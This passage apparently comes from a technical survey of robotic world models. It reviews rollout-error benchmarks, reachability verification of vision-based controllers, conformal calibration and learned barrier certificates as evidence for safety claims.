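*Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) tests whether a better memory slows this growth. Two versions of a model started from the same images, followed the robot's true actions and generated 64 frames. The test measured errors after 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64 frames with LPIPS, a score for the visible difference between two images (lower is better). The versions had similar scores at first, but the gap grew with the horizon. On the RT-1 robot data, the ordinary version scored 0.233 at 64 frames and the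 one with better memory scored 0.204.

Other tests use longer rollouts. *WorldCycle* (2026) compares rollouts of 125, 253 and 381 frames with matching movements, so that differences come mainly from accumulated error. Some movements return to their starting point, so the final image should match the first. *WALL-SS* (2026) extends rollouts to 60 seconds and also measures how far the robot's hand strays from its true path. Measuring the hand's path comes closer to the evidence required for a safety claim, because a small visual error can hide whether the hand is touching something.

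Longer rollouts can still be useful for training. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), robot policies trained on imagined rollouts of 50 steps did better than those trained on 25 or 10. A policy can learn from a model with errors because a test on the real robot decides whether it works, but verifying a failure probability requires the model to be right about failures.

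None of these scores can replace δ or Δ in a bound, because they are averages over test sequences and a bound requires a limit that holds for every state and action. Most of the tests also replay recorded actions, but a policy that reacts to the predicted images would respond to their errors and might enter states that the recordings never reached.

### What researchers have verified

The strongest proofs use a neural model for only one part of the system. Verifying a controller that steers by camera requires predicting what the camera would show in each state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a network that turns a state, such as a position and speed, into an image. The verifier then follows a set of possible states through the image network, the controller and the equations of motion, one step at a time.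 The paper tests the method on four vision-based control problems.

A single image per state leaves out changes in viewing conditions. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) adds inputs for physical conditions, each with a known range, and the verifier covers every combination within those ranges. The property is reach-avoid, meaning that the system reaches a goal within a finite horizon without entering a forbidden region. The verifier's approximation errors also accumulate, because each step starts from the slightly enlarged set produced by the previous step. A completed proof applies only to the images that the network generates, and this network was trained on simulated camera images.

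When the motion model is learned, the guarantees are usually statistical. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) plans in a latent space, a compressed description that a network computes from camera images. It uses conformal calibration, which measures the model's errors on separate test runs and takes a high percentile as a safety margin. With 99 test runs, the error on a new run has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest test error. This holds only if the new run comes from the same distribution, so the guarantee no longer applies if a new policy visits different states. A margin that fails at most once in a million runs would need at least 999,999 test runs.

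Networks can also learn a safety certificate, a function whose value shows whether a state is safe. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that a learned certificate guarantees nothing by itself, because the network only approximates the function. Separately running the controller many times from states that the certificate rates as safe can show that the controller stays safe for a fixed time T with high probability. If those runs use a learned model, the result applies only to that model.

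A certificate can in principle cover an unlimited horizon. A barrier function, for example, separates safe states from unsafe ones, and if no single step can cross the barrier, the system stays safe forever. *No Free Checker* (2026) describes conditions under which a barrier learned in latent space also holds for the real system. These conditions require the latent motion to match the true motion closely enough. In the robot example with K = 0.9, if the error is at most 1 millimetre at every step, a predicted path that always stays more than 10 millimetres from obstacles is safe forever. A single unmodelled slip of 20 millimetres would break this guarantee, however rare such slips are, and a low average error on test data cannot rule one out.
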